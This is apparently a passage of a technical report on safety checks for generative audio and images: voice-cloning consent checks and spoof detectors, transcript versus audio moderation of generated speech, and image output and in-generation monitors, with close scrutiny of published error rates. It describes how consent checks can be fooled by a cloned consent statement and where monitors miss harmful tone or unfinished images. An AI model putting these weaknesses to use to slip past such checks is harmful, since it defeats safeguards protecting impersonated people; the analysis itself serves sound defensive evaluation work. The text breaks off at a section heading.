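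Some services have not asked for proof that the speaker agreed. In 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Biometric Update reported that some only had the customer tick a box to confirm the speaker's permission. Speechify was one of the six, and its consent recording is a stricter rule than a tick-box. xAI's *Custom Voices*, a guide for developers, lists an audio file as the only required item and includes no step for recording consent, though xAI may run checks that the guide leaves out. xAI offers the feature only in the United States, excluding Illinois.

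### When the consent recording is itself a clone

A person who wants to clone someone else's voice could use a different program to produce the consent statement, and could easily prepare it in advance if the required sentence is published. Changing the sentence for every request would stop people from reusing an old recording, but speech software can read out a new sentence just as easily.

Speaker verification is poorly suited to catching a cloned voice, because it measures how much two voices resemble each other and a good clone resembles its target. Hong and colleagues trained three open-source cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, and set their verifier's threshold for a false-acceptance rate of 0.01%. The verifier still accepted 43% of the clips from one program, 56% from another and 83% from the third. The clips' average similarity to the real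 speakers was between 0.56 and 0.68, close to or inside the normal range for genuine speech. The researchers did not test any cloning service's consent check, but a service that relied on similarity alone would have the same weakness.

The results are also evidence against a method in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* that classifies a clip as synthetic if it does not match the claimed speaker's reference. The method works only as long as cloned voices differ measurably from the voices they imitate.

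A service therefore needs a separate detector that looks for traces left by speech generators. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, report on a public competition in which 53 teams built such detectors. The recordings came from almost 2,000 people using their own equipment, and the 16 methods used to make the fakes in the final test were absent from the training data. Afterwards, four of the five best teams ran their detectors on other collections, using 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake clips from each:

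| Test data | EER of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone and internet calls | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| Clips of celebrities and politicians found online | 6.9% to 14.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors overfit, meaning they learn the quirks of particular datasets instead of something common to all synthetic speech. Progress in speech generation can't explain these results, since the detectors did worse on older fakes than on recent ones.

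Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own detector. Its EER was 0.83% on fakes from the programs it had trained on and 24.84% on fakes from eight others, although the second test had only 326 clips. Background noise raised the EER to 16.24%, but adding noise to the training data brought it down to 2.55%. Noise is the easier problem to fix because engineers can simulate it in advance, which they can't do for a generator that doesn't exist yet.

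Compression can also make genuine and synthetic speech harder to tell apart. Some newer audio formats compress speech with a neural network, which can leave traces in genuine recordings like those in synthetic ones. In the competition, this kind of compression was the hardest for detectors to handle. A detector that relied on these traces could reject a voice's real owner because of the file format.

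A detector that separates real from fake speech well can still fail if its threshold is wrong. An EER is calculated at a threshold chosen using the correct answers, but a service has to set its threshold beforehand. Wang and colleagues therefore also scored the teams at a threshold fixed in advance, about −0.64 on a scale where higher scores mean speech is more likely to be genuine. The detector that best separated the two classes produced scores between 0 and 1, so it would have accepted every fake at that threshold. Converting its scores to the intended scale largely solved the problem.

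### Checking the speaker and the source together

A consent check should accept a recording only if it is real speech from the right person. The competition had a separate track for systems that combine both tests. Wang and colleagues scored them with a weighted sum of three error rates:

cost = 1.58 · R + 0.16 · A + 0.84 · S

R is the rate at which the system rejects the right person, A the rate at which it accepts other real people, and S the rate at which it accepts synthetic speech. A system that accepts everything scores 1, and lower scores are better. A system that rejected the right person 2% of the time, accepted other real people 1% of the time and accepted synthetic speech 4.4% of the time would score about 0.07.

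That was the best result among teams allowed to start from networks trained on outside speech, and the next four scored between 0.11 and 0.14. Teams restricted to the competition's own data scored 0.28 at best. A newer system, described in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), scored 0.092, which would have placed second. But its training included all seven compression methods found in the test recordings, and a service can't know how every upload has been compressed. All these scores use the threshold that works best on the test data, so a deployed system would probably do worse.

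### Recognising protected voices

Some services also keep a list of voices that nobody may clone. ElevenLabs calls them "no-go voices". According to the company's *An update on our preparation for elections*, its list covers hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities. *What are No-Go Voices?* adds that the company is still extending the safeguard to other languages. ElevenLabs acknowledges in *Safety* that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones, but it gives no rates.

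Comparing a generated voice with a list of known voices can catch some cases that a consent check can't. OpenAI lets any customer of its developer service create a GPT-Live voice from a written description, with no consent recording because there is no recorded speaker. It tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, but a description of pitch, accent and texture might still produce a voice that resembles someone, and only a comparison would reveal the resemblance.

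Comparing one voice with many references creates more chances for error. Suppose a service compares each upload with 500 protected voices, and each comparison has a false-match rate of 0.01%. If the errors are independent, about 4.9% of ordinary customers will match somebody on the list. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but let through more clones of protected voices.

There is little independent evidence on this task. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, built a detector for celebrity voices, children's voices and harmful sounds by adding a small classifier to an existing speaker-verification network. On the speech in their own benchmark, it identified these features correctly in 83% of clips, compared with 36% for Gemini 3, a general model given the same task. This suggests that a specialised network helps, but a single accuracy figure does not separate missed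 celebrities from false alarms. Their results on clips from ElevenLabs are also inconsistent. They report that the detector judged the sound correctly in 79% of cases, but the full system judged both the sound and the words correctly in 89%.

A list of public figures protects only the people on it. Consumer Reports notes that scammers have used cloned voices to pose as relatives in distress. Those relatives are private people who are unlikely to be on any list, so their protection depends on the consent check.

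## What does a monitor miss if it reads only the transcript of generated audio?

A service has to check the words as well as the voice, because a permitted voice can still say forbidden words. It usually does this by running a text classifier on a transcript. The classifier doesn't receive the audio, so it can't recover anything that the speech recognition software left out or got wrong.

### Reusing a text monitor

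Monitoring the transcript lets a company reuse its existing text monitor, including the policies and training data behind it. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of the user's and the model's speech, and blocked the output for certain high-severity categories. It also used the classifier to filter requests for erotic or violent speech, which it thought could be more evocative or harmful than the same words in writing.

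OpenAI had some evidence that text safeguards carry over to speech. When it converted its text safety tests to audio, 93% of the spoken replies were not unsafe, compared with 95% of the written ones. But these figures measure the model's behaviour rather than a monitor's performance. OpenAI also scored the spoken replies from their transcripts, so a reply with harmless words and a menacing tone would have passed.

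Developers who build on OpenAI's models can check replies in two ways. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the older one, a chain design, for services whose replies need approval before the synthesiser reads them aloud. The other uses a model that produces speech directly, which makes text and sound harder to keep in step. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* warns that the transcript of the user's latest words may arrive after the model has begun to reply. Another version of *Building Voice Agents* describes output checks that run while the reply is being returned and can cut it off. These checks read text that the model outputs alongside the speech, so they avoid recognition errors but would miss any sound that the text doesn't mention.

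### When the transcript is wrong

Recognition errors are common, though they may matter less than one would expect. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21% of transcripts were inaccurate in a check of 1,954 English and Spanish clips. The clips came from a collection of speech labelled for toxicity, which covers profanity, threats, hate speech and similar language. Correcting the transcripts improved the text classifiers' overall scores. It had almost no effect on one important kind of false alarm that came from the classifiers themselves, which flagged harmless clips for mentioning a group such as women or Muslims.

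Access to the sound doesn't reliably help a monitor when the harm is in the words. Bell and colleagues also compared two versions of a classifier trained on speech and text, only one of which could use the sound when it judged a clip. That version had higher precision and flagged fewer harmless clips that mentioned groups. However, its F1 score was the lowest of the four systems in the study, so it must have missed more toxic speech than the version that read only transcripts. *MuTox* (2024), which introduced the collection and the classifier, reports averages over 30 languages. The two versions were almost equal when they had no training examples in the language being tested, and the transcript version was better when they did.

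### When the words are harmless

Sound matters more when the delivery makes a sentence harmful. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToxiAlert-Bench, a collection of 32,561 English clips. In 6,728 of them, the harm comes only from delivery, such as a sexual or frightening tone. For some of these clips, GPT-4o wrote emotionally charged sentences with no explicit language and a speech synthesiser performed them in character, so a text monitor would find nothing harmful in the transcript.

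Ba and colleagues asked two general audio models where the harm in each clip came from, and both did badly. For harm in the delivery, GPT-4o Audio had an F1 score of 0.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 19.6%. The researchers' own detector, ToxiAlert, scored 83.3%, but they had trained it on clips from the same collection.

Their test of a commercial moderation service from the Chinese company NetEase is harder to interpret. The service separated harmful from harmless clips with 50.5% accuracy. About half the clips are harmless, so a monitor that never flagged anything would score about the same. But the service also caught only 0.2% of the toxic clips in an older collection labeled on words alone, which missing tone can't explain. It may have been checking for different kinds of violation.

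On the older collection, ToxiAlert caught 80.9% of the toxic clips but also wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. The second figure is calculated from its balanced accuracy of 72.3%, which is the average of its accuracy on toxic clips and its accuracy on harmless clips. The same calculation gives GPT-4o Audio a false-positive rate of about 10%, though it caught only 48.5% of the toxic clips.

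A transcript also omits who seems to be speaking and what else is audible. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests voice assistants on requests whose words are harmless but whose sound changes the right response. In one case, a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. In another, the model has to judge whether a physics explanation with sexual moaning in the background is suitable for teaching. The light bulb case suggests that an output monitor sometimes needs the user's voice as well as the reply. Step-by-step instructions may be fine for an adult but unsafe for a child, and the two conversations could have identical transcripts.

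A monitor that reads only the transcript can also raise false alarms because it misses the background sound. *AOR-Bench* (2026) collects speech whose words look harmful but whose background makes the whole clip benign. An example might be a threat in a radio play, which the monitor can't recognize as part of a performance from the threat's words alone.

### Music and other sounds

When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it acknowledged that scoring a transcript does not capture background noises or sound effects. It built separate filters to detect and block output containing music, so that the model would not reproduce copyrighted material. A transcript may contain a song's lyrics but not its melody, and an instrumental piece has no words to transcribe. OpenAI also updated some of its text filters for audio conversations and, during a limited early release, instructed the model not to sing.

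It published no error rates for the music filters. Their task was fairly simple, though, because a voice assistant can do most of its work without music, so the system could block all of it. A service that generates songs can't block all music. It would have to judge whether a new song is too close to a protected one, which is more like comparing a voice with a list of protected voices.

### The live checks on GPT-Live

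GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has safeguards that check both what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. OpenAI designed these safeguards to be on par with those for its text models and added some specific to voice.

The system's responses range from steering the reply to ending the conversation, and it can also display support resources as text. Steering does little harm when the alarm is false, so a graded system can use a lower threshold for its mildest response. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI has built automated monitors that may interrupt and end the call, or worsen the service for people who repeatedly misuse it. GPT-Live also passes more complex work to OpenAI's flagship models, whose own safeguards then apply.

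Two tables in the system card show how safe the model's responses were, not how accurate these checks are. OpenAI generated a response to each prompt and judged whether it was safe. On difficult recordings from real users, for example, GPT-Live-1 had a safety score of 0.97 for illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for the previous voice model. These scores don't measure whether a monitor would catch the unsafe responses that remain.

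OpenAI gives no recall or false-positive rate for the live checks. It also doesn't say whether they run on a transcript, the audio or both, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks would detect a harmful tone.

### Giving the monitor the sound

The obvious remedy is to give the monitor the audio itself. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study by TikTok researchers, compared a model that read transcripts with one that received the sound, and gave both contextual information about each item. The test material was videos and live streams from TikTok, which include user uploads as well as AI-generated media. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise a monitor's precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.12 on the sexual material and 0.08 on the violent material, the shares of violations in the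 two test sets.

| What the model received | Sexual violations | Violent violations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Sound, with the language and vision parts frozen | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Sound, with the whole model trained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Sound clearly helped with sexual material, where the evidence is often not in the words. The gain for violence was small enough that it could be due to chance. In both cases, more than half of the improvement came from training the whole model rather than from replacing the transcript with sound. Ye and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tone from the effect of transcription errors.

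Better speech recognition does not guarantee better moderation. One study trained two versions of an audio moderation model with the same budget but different mixtures of tasks. The version trained more on speech recognition made errors on 20% of a multilingual test, compared with 30% for the version trained more on reasoning about audio. Yet it scored lower at detecting sexual violations (0.459 against 0.565) and violent ones (0.517 against 0.580).

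A model can also detect a cue and fail to use it. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) kept a speaker's words fixed, changed only the delivery and asked audio models which of two replies was better. In some cases a model could identify the speaker's tone, and chose the right reply when the tone was described in writing, but chose the wrong one when judging from the audio. Wang and colleagues found the same gap in the assistants they tested with VoxSafeBench. A monitor made by prompting a general audio model could therefore recognise a child's voice and still judge the clip by its words alone.

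### AudioGuard's two branches

AudioGuard, which Kang and colleagues published in April 2026, deals with this problem by scoring each cue separately and combining the scores with fixed rules. One branch, SoundGuard, is the detector built on a speaker-verification network. It reads the waveform and produces scores for a child's voice, for each of more than 6,000 public figures and for harmful sounds such as gunfire, screams, crashes and sexual noises, but it has no category for music.

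The other branch, ContentGuard, follows the usual method. The speech recognition system Whisper transcribes the audio, and a small language model, TextGuard, judges the transcript. TextGuard has 15 categories of harm, including fraud, self-harm and misinformation. Kang and colleagues prepared it for recognition errors by turning text into speech and back into text during training. This raised its accuracy on the words of the speech clips from 90.2% to 93.6%.

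Each rule names the scores it needs and sets a threshold for each:

φ_r(s, c) = (s_k ≥ τ_k for every k in S_r) ∧ (c_ℓ ≥ τ_ℓ for every ℓ in C_r)

Here, s is the list of sound scores and c is the list of content scores. S_r and C_r are the sound cues and content risks that rule r uses, the τ values are the thresholds, and ∧ means "and". The rule triggers only if every score it uses reaches its threshold. A rule against gunfire can use a sound score alone. The system then maps the triggered rules to an action, such as allowing the clip, blocking it or sending it for review, and uses an order of priority to settle conflicts.

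Suppose a rule covers sexual content in a child's voice, and both thresholds are 0.5. With invented scores, it would treat four clips as follows:

| Clip | Child's voice | Sexual content | Does the rule trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice, sexual words | 0.90 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Child's voice, bedtime story | 0.90 | 0.03 | No |
| Adult's voice, sexual words | 0.05 | 0.80 | No |
| Possibly a child's voice, explicit words | 0.45 | 0.99 | No |

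A transcript monitor would treat the first and third clips alike if their words were the same, but the rule distinguishes them. A company can also change its policy by editing the rules, without retraining either branch. The rule misses the fourth clip because one score is just below its threshold, even though the other is very high. In the weighted average that Anthropic uses for text, the high score could compensate for the lower one. Requiring two detections also lowers recall. If each branch caught 90% of the cases it should and their errors were independent, the rule would catch 81%.

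### How strong are AudioGuard's results?

Kang and colleagues also built a benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, because most existing tests only turned harmful text into speech. They took rules from the published policies of more than 20 platforms for podcasts, calls, messaging and streaming. They then collected sound effects, cloned the voices of public figures and synthesised speech that broke the rules. The benchmark has more than 10,000 clips in 17 languages, including harmless clips chosen to cause false alarms, such as sirens in films and sensitive words in lessons.

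In the main comparison, a verdict counts as correct only if the system gets both the sound label and the content label right. For clips without speech, only the sound label counts. The "other benchmarks" row below shows the average result on four test sets from other researchers.

| Test material | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
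| AudioSafetyBench, other sounds | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| AudioSafetyBench, clips from ElevenLabs | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| Other benchmarks | 87.6% | 83.6% | 82.3% |
| All seven test sets | 87.1% | 74.0% | 67.2% |

AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 by 13 percentage points overall, but by only 4 on material from other researchers. Most of the advantage therefore comes from a benchmark that AudioGuard's own developers designed around the same categories as the monitor.

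The large gap on speech comes almost entirely from labelling voices. On the words alone, Gemini 3 was right 93.4% of the time, practically the same as TextGuard. But to get the voice label right, the general models had to give a celebrity's name in exactly the expected form, while SoundGuard chose from a fixed list of identities. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and if GPT-Audio had similar training, it would have lost marks for refusing as trained. Many services need only a warning that the voice is protected, not the person's name.

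Requiring two correct labels can also make a useful monitor score badly. If Gemini 3 recognised sexual content but missed the child's voice, its answer counted as a failure, even though a service that forbids all sexual speech would have blocked the clip. The same error would be serious for a service that allows sexual speech from adults. A joint score can't distinguish these cases, and Kang and colleagues don't publish separate figures for recall and false positives.

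Kang and colleagues kept an unsafe clip only if an ordinary transcript-based monitor had failed to flag it. This makes the benchmark suitably difficult, but the results can't show what share of harmful audio such a monitor would miss in normal use. TextGuard's high accuracy on the words also suggests that a text monitor trained for the task could detect many of these clips from a transcript.

TextGuard, which was trained only on English examples, had an F1 score of 86.2% in English but only 56.2% to 69.2% in the other 16 languages. It still outperformed the untrained model in every language.

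Some published numbers besides the ElevenLabs results also conflict. For clips without speech, the joint score and the sound-only score should be identical, but Gemini 3 scored 74.9% on one and 57.3% on the other. On one of the outside benchmarks, Gemini 3's joint score is 90.0% even though it judged the content correctly only 72.3% of the time, which is impossible if the joint score requires both labels to be right. These conflicts make the exact size of AudioGuard's lead uncertain, even on the outside material.

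Independent testing would help, but the largest recent comparison doesn't include AudioGuard. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 other models as monitors of users' requests, not of generated speech. On one set of harmful requests presented in different media, the models caught an average of 90% of the spoken ones and 86% of the written ones. The researchers then replaced the audio in some harmful requests with silence. Most models flagged few or none of the silent clips, but three flagged between 84% and 100% of them. One of those three had flagged none until the researchers trained it to be a better monitor.

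## How are generated images checked, and can one be stopped before it is finished?

Users normally see nothing until an image is finished, so a monitor can check the whole image before the user sees it, whereas a streaming text monitor has to work from the opening of a response. False alarms are still a problem because of the number of images. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion a week with the company's models. If a monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate checked all of them, the service would withhold about 3 million harmless images a week.

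### The monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.5

ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses the same model to check prompts, uploaded pictures and generated images. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model and trained it to reason about a prompt's intent as well as the content rules.

Intent matters most when a user edits a photograph. A photograph of a politician is harmless on its own, and so is a request to add handcuffs and two police officers, but together they produce a false picture of an arrest. The system therefore analyses the upload and the prompt together. OpenAI expects that, without safeguards, the new generator's realism would make such deepfakes (convincing fakes of real people or events) more persuasive.

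The monitor also has to read any writing in an image. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, describes prompting the generator for images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make toxins. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help. OpenAI then wrote a biological-risk policy for images, which the safety reasoning model applies to every input and output. On 772 test images of this kind, OpenAI found the monitor about as accurate as its text monitors for the same risk.

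### What the adversarial test measures

OpenAI tested the 2.5 system with prompts written to produce violating images. The main model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, returned a safe image for 77.0% of them. The system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user. The figures for Images 2.0 were 75.2%, 23.1% and 1.64%. The drop in unsafe images is not statistically significant, so the test doesn't establish that the newer system lets fewer unsafe images through.

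One way to summarise the result is to leave out the safe images and calculate how many of the other attempts the system blocked:

blocked / (blocked + shown) = 21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09) ≈ 95%

The same calculation for each category gives the last column of this table:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Blocked / (blocked + shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
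| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

Some of these groups are small. OpenAI doesn't publish the counts, but the percentages for extremism fit a group of 39 prompts. With a group that size, a system that showed an unsafe image 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The percentages for wrongdoing fit 245 prompts, of which the system blocked 25 and showed an unsafe image for 7. With only 32 cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 89%, still well below the 99% for sexual content. OpenAI doesn't explain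 the gap, but a possible reason is that nudity is usually easy to see, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like any other diagram.

The 95% includes every request that the earlier checks blocked, some of which might have produced a safe image, so it is not the output monitor's recall. *InGuard* reports that in tests by Alibaba's researchers, three kinds of prompt filter flagged between 35% and 49% of the requests whose images turned out to be safe. Their test set contains many borderline prompts, so the rate on ordinary requests would be much lower, but OpenAI's adversarial prompts are also far from ordinary. If half of the requests that OpenAI blocked would have produced safe images, the system would have stopped about 91% of the violations instead of 95%.

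The ratio also rewards excessive blocking. A system that refused every request would score 100%, and the test contains no harmless prompts to show that it blocks too much. Neither system card gives a false-positive rate.

### The output check on its own

The April 2026 card for Images 2.0 comes closer to measuring the monitor itself. OpenAI generated images from adversarial prompts, had an automated grader judge each one ten times, and used the consensus as the verdict. It then determined which violating images each check would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

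| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the output monitor has a recall of 87.3%. In live use, it would check only the images that the prompt check had let through. The prompt check missed 156 violating images in standard mode, and the output monitor caught 129 of them (83%). In thinking mode, the output monitor caught 184 of the 242 that the prompt check missed (76%).

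The two checks work well together because they mostly fail on different images. If their errors were independent, 2.9% of violations would get past both checks in standard mode, and 3.9% actually do. In thinking mode, the corresponding figures are 12.1% and 12.5%.

Thinking mode has much lower recall but shows almost the same share of unsafe images. OpenAI explains that it trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so there are fewer violations to catch. Those that remain are probably harder cases. The prompt may also be less useful for predicting the picture when the system adds its own research and planning, which would help explain why the prompt check caught less than half. OpenAI's headline figure, the share of outputs that were safe or blocked, is 99.2% for thinking mode and 99.1% for standard mode. This figure does not show that the checks miss three times as large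 a share of violations in thinking mode as in standard mode.

Scores from different cards are not comparable either. Images 2.0 would have shown unsafe images for 0.87% of attempts in the April test and 1.64% in the September test. The rates probably differ because the prompts or the grading changed.

### Classifiers that other developers can use

Open image generators have had safety checkers for years. Stable Diffusion, an early open model, has a built-in checker that flags sexual content. It uses CLIP, a network that represents pictures and phrases as comparable lists of numbers. *InGuard* lists three other checkers from the same period. NudeNet detects nudity and particular body parts, Q16 flags images people would consider morally inappropriate, and a classifier from the LAION project filters training images. None was designed to cover everything a service might forbid, so a developer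 who wants to block gore or copyrighted characters has to test or adapt them first.

These older tools are still in use. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, combine NudeNet's score with that of OpenAI's moderation model. A newer type of open monitor is a language model that can also read images. LlavaGuard, for example, takes a written policy and an image and returns a rating, a category and a short reason. A developer can change what it should block by editing the policy, whereas an older classifier would need new training data.

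Alibaba also reports false-alarm rates, which OpenAI leaves out. Its researchers trained an ordinary image classifier to find pornography, gore and five copyrighted characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob, in finished images from five open generators. The classifier caught 95.5% of the violations in images from one generator, Z-Image-Turbo, and flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. Across all five generators, the false-alarm rate ranged from 4.0% to 8.8%. These rates would be far too high for a popular service, although the test set includes many borderline images, such as suggestive but non-explicit ones.

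Companies use dedicated classifiers to detect sexual images of children, the most serious category. OpenAI compares uploads with a library of known abuse images and also screens them with a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. Matching against known images can't help much with newly generated ones, because they are not in any library.

In November 2026 OpenAI released its own CSAM classifier, free to vetted organisations, with a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that it flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool and found about the same number of abusive ones. If the two tools found exactly the same number, precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, would rise by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, whatever the base rate. But OpenAI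 tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded, so the result shows how it performs as an input filter.

Results from the first outside users are harder to compare. The company fal reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which measures precision for those flags only. SafetyKit reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall for one type of image. Neither figure measures how often the classifier would flag a harmless generated picture.

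### FlowGuard and the rough preview

All of these classifiers need a finished image, so generation runs to the end even if the picture is recognisably pornographic by step 20 of 50. In-generation detection is meant to catch such images early so that the remaining steps can be skipped.

*FlowGuard*, published by researchers at Fudan University in April 2026, turns the unfinished latent into a small, blurred picture and classifies that. It replaces the generator's decoder, itself a large neural network, with a linear map:

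x̂ = W · z + b

Here z is the current latent, x̂ is the preview, and W and b are numbers chosen to make the preview as close as possible to the real decoder's output. The preview is 128 by 128 pixels, compared with 1,024 by 1,024 for the full image, and its colours are slightly off, but the classifier only needs to recognise the subject. The smallest of these maps has 12 parameters, and the researchers found that 100 pairs of latents and images were enough to train one.

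The preview is still noisy, so FlowGuard applies a low-pass filter. A Fourier transform separates the picture into coarse patterns, such as the outline of a body, and fine ones, such as grain. The filter discards the fine patterns and converts the rest back into a picture. This removes much of the noise, along with any small details.

The classifier trains first on easier previews, from steps 30 to 49, where little noise is left, and then on harder ones from steps 20 to 30. The loss also penalises it for giving different scores to different steps of the same image. Every preview gets the label of the finished image. Labelling partial outputs this way caused false alarms in streaming text monitors, but it is less of a problem here because even an unfinished image roughly shows the whole picture.

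With training in stages, the average F1 score rises from 0.75 at the noisiest steps to 0.95 at the last one. A version trained without stages peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49, because it had learned to handle one level of noise and did badly on cleaner pictures.

FlowGuard's main test checked images at step 20 of 50. Its F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.90 on five generators whose images it had trained on, and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. For a new generator, the researchers fitted only a new linear map and left the classifier unchanged.

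About half of the test images were unsafe, so a monitor that flags everything would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.5 and an F1 score of about 0.67. FlowGuard's F1 score of 0.75 at the noisiest steps is only slightly better. Even on Stable Diffusion 3, where FlowGuard did best, it flagged about 8% of harmless images at step 20, judging by its precision and recall.

FlowGuard's lead over existing classifiers is uncertain. The Falconsai classifier flagged every preview, which suggests that classifiers made for finished pictures don't work on noisy ones. But two of the published results for another generator, Flux2, can't both be true of the same test set. Falconsai flagged every image and was right 55% of the time, which would mean that 55% of the images were unsafe. LlavaGuard caught no unsafe images and was also right 55% of the time, which would mean that at least 55% were safe.

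*FlowGuard* also reports that its linear map cut the time for turning latents into pictures from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by more than 97%. These savings apply to making the previews, not to generating the image. The 8.1 seconds probably covers many decodings, because Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, made a complete image in 2.4 seconds with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator in FlowGuard's memory test. A service that checked only a few steps wouldn't need that many decodings.

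### InGuard's estimate of the finished latent

InGuard, which Alibaba released in September 2026, uses the generator's own prediction to estimate the finished latent and gives that estimate directly to a classifier, without making a picture. FlowGuard instead looks at the current latent, which still contains much of the noise.

Image classifiers learn from pictures with three colour channels, but a latent has a different number of channels with different meanings. Alibaba's researchers therefore trained their detector in two phases. First, they trained it to produce, from a picture's latent, the same internal features that an existing image network produces from the picture itself. This phase needs no safety labels, and making a latent from an existing photograph takes 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Second, they trained the detector on labelled latents from real generations, which take 5 to 28 seconds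 each to produce. On Z-Image-Turbo, a detector that went through the first phase and was then trained on 5,000 labelled examples did about as well as one trained on 20,000 without the first phase.

InGuard classifies the image after 44% to 50% of the generation steps, depending on the generator. Its average F1 score at that point was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points below that of the classifier for finished images. On Z-Image-Turbo, recall was almost the same (95.6% against 95.5%), and false alarms rose from 8.8% to 9.4%. Performance dropped more on InternVL-U, where recall fell from 93.4% to 90.9%.

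The complete InGuard system also has a prompt classifier and a way of altering risky prompts. It interfered with 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, whereas a conventional pair of prompt and image filters interfered with 9.3% to 10.6%. Both systems ended with a safe image or a block for 97% to 99% of all requests. On some generators, the whole system has a lower false-alarm rate than its own detector because the system figure leaves out every request whose prompt looked risky, even if the image was safe, and false alarms are most likely in that group. *InGuard* also compares the two systems at different thresholds, so some of the improvement may come from the thresholds.

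### CSTI and the effect of the prompt

Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, stops generation even earlier. It resembles the probes that read a language model's hidden states.

Many image generators use a technique called classifier-free guidance. At every step they run the network twice on the same latent, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one, and then exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. CSTI reuses those two computations. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, it takes the internal activations from one layer and subtracts one set from the other:

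D = H(prompt) − H(empty prompt)

D contains the effect of the prompt on the emerging picture. For each channel of D, CSTI records the average value and the typical size. It then joins the numbers from all three steps into one list and calculates a single risk score from it with a linear formula. Each detector covers one kind of harm in one generator and needs only 400 training examples, none of them attacks. The method doesn't work on fast generators that skip the run with the empty prompt.

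To set the threshold, Li and colleagues score 200 other harmless requests. CSTI stops an image if no more than 14 of those 200 score at least as high. In theory, this keeps the false-positive rate at or below 7.5%, provided that later harmless requests resemble the 200. CSTI's measured rate was 4.2%, but versions that used only step 5, 10 or 15 had rates of 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%. Those rates exceed 7.5%, which suggests that the harmless requests in the final test differed from the 200.

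With its threshold set to give 5% false positives, CSTI caught 92.4% to 95.8% of unsafe requests, depending on the generator. Stopping after step 15 cut the time spent on a request by 61% to 72%. With the generator SDXL, for example, the time fell from 6.6 seconds to 1.9.

Li and colleagues count a flagged unsafe prompt as a hit whether or not it would have led to an unsafe picture, so their figure measures the share of unsafe prompts caught rather than the share of unsafe pictures. In some ways, CSTI is an input filter that runs inside the generator. Like input filters generally, it has trouble with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After the researchers adapted it with 200 examples from a collection of such requests, it wrongly stopped 5.3% of the collection with one generator and 8.3% with another. A plain text classifier flagged 38%.

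### Is it worth stopping early?

The three methods differ in what they read and in how much work a new generator requires:

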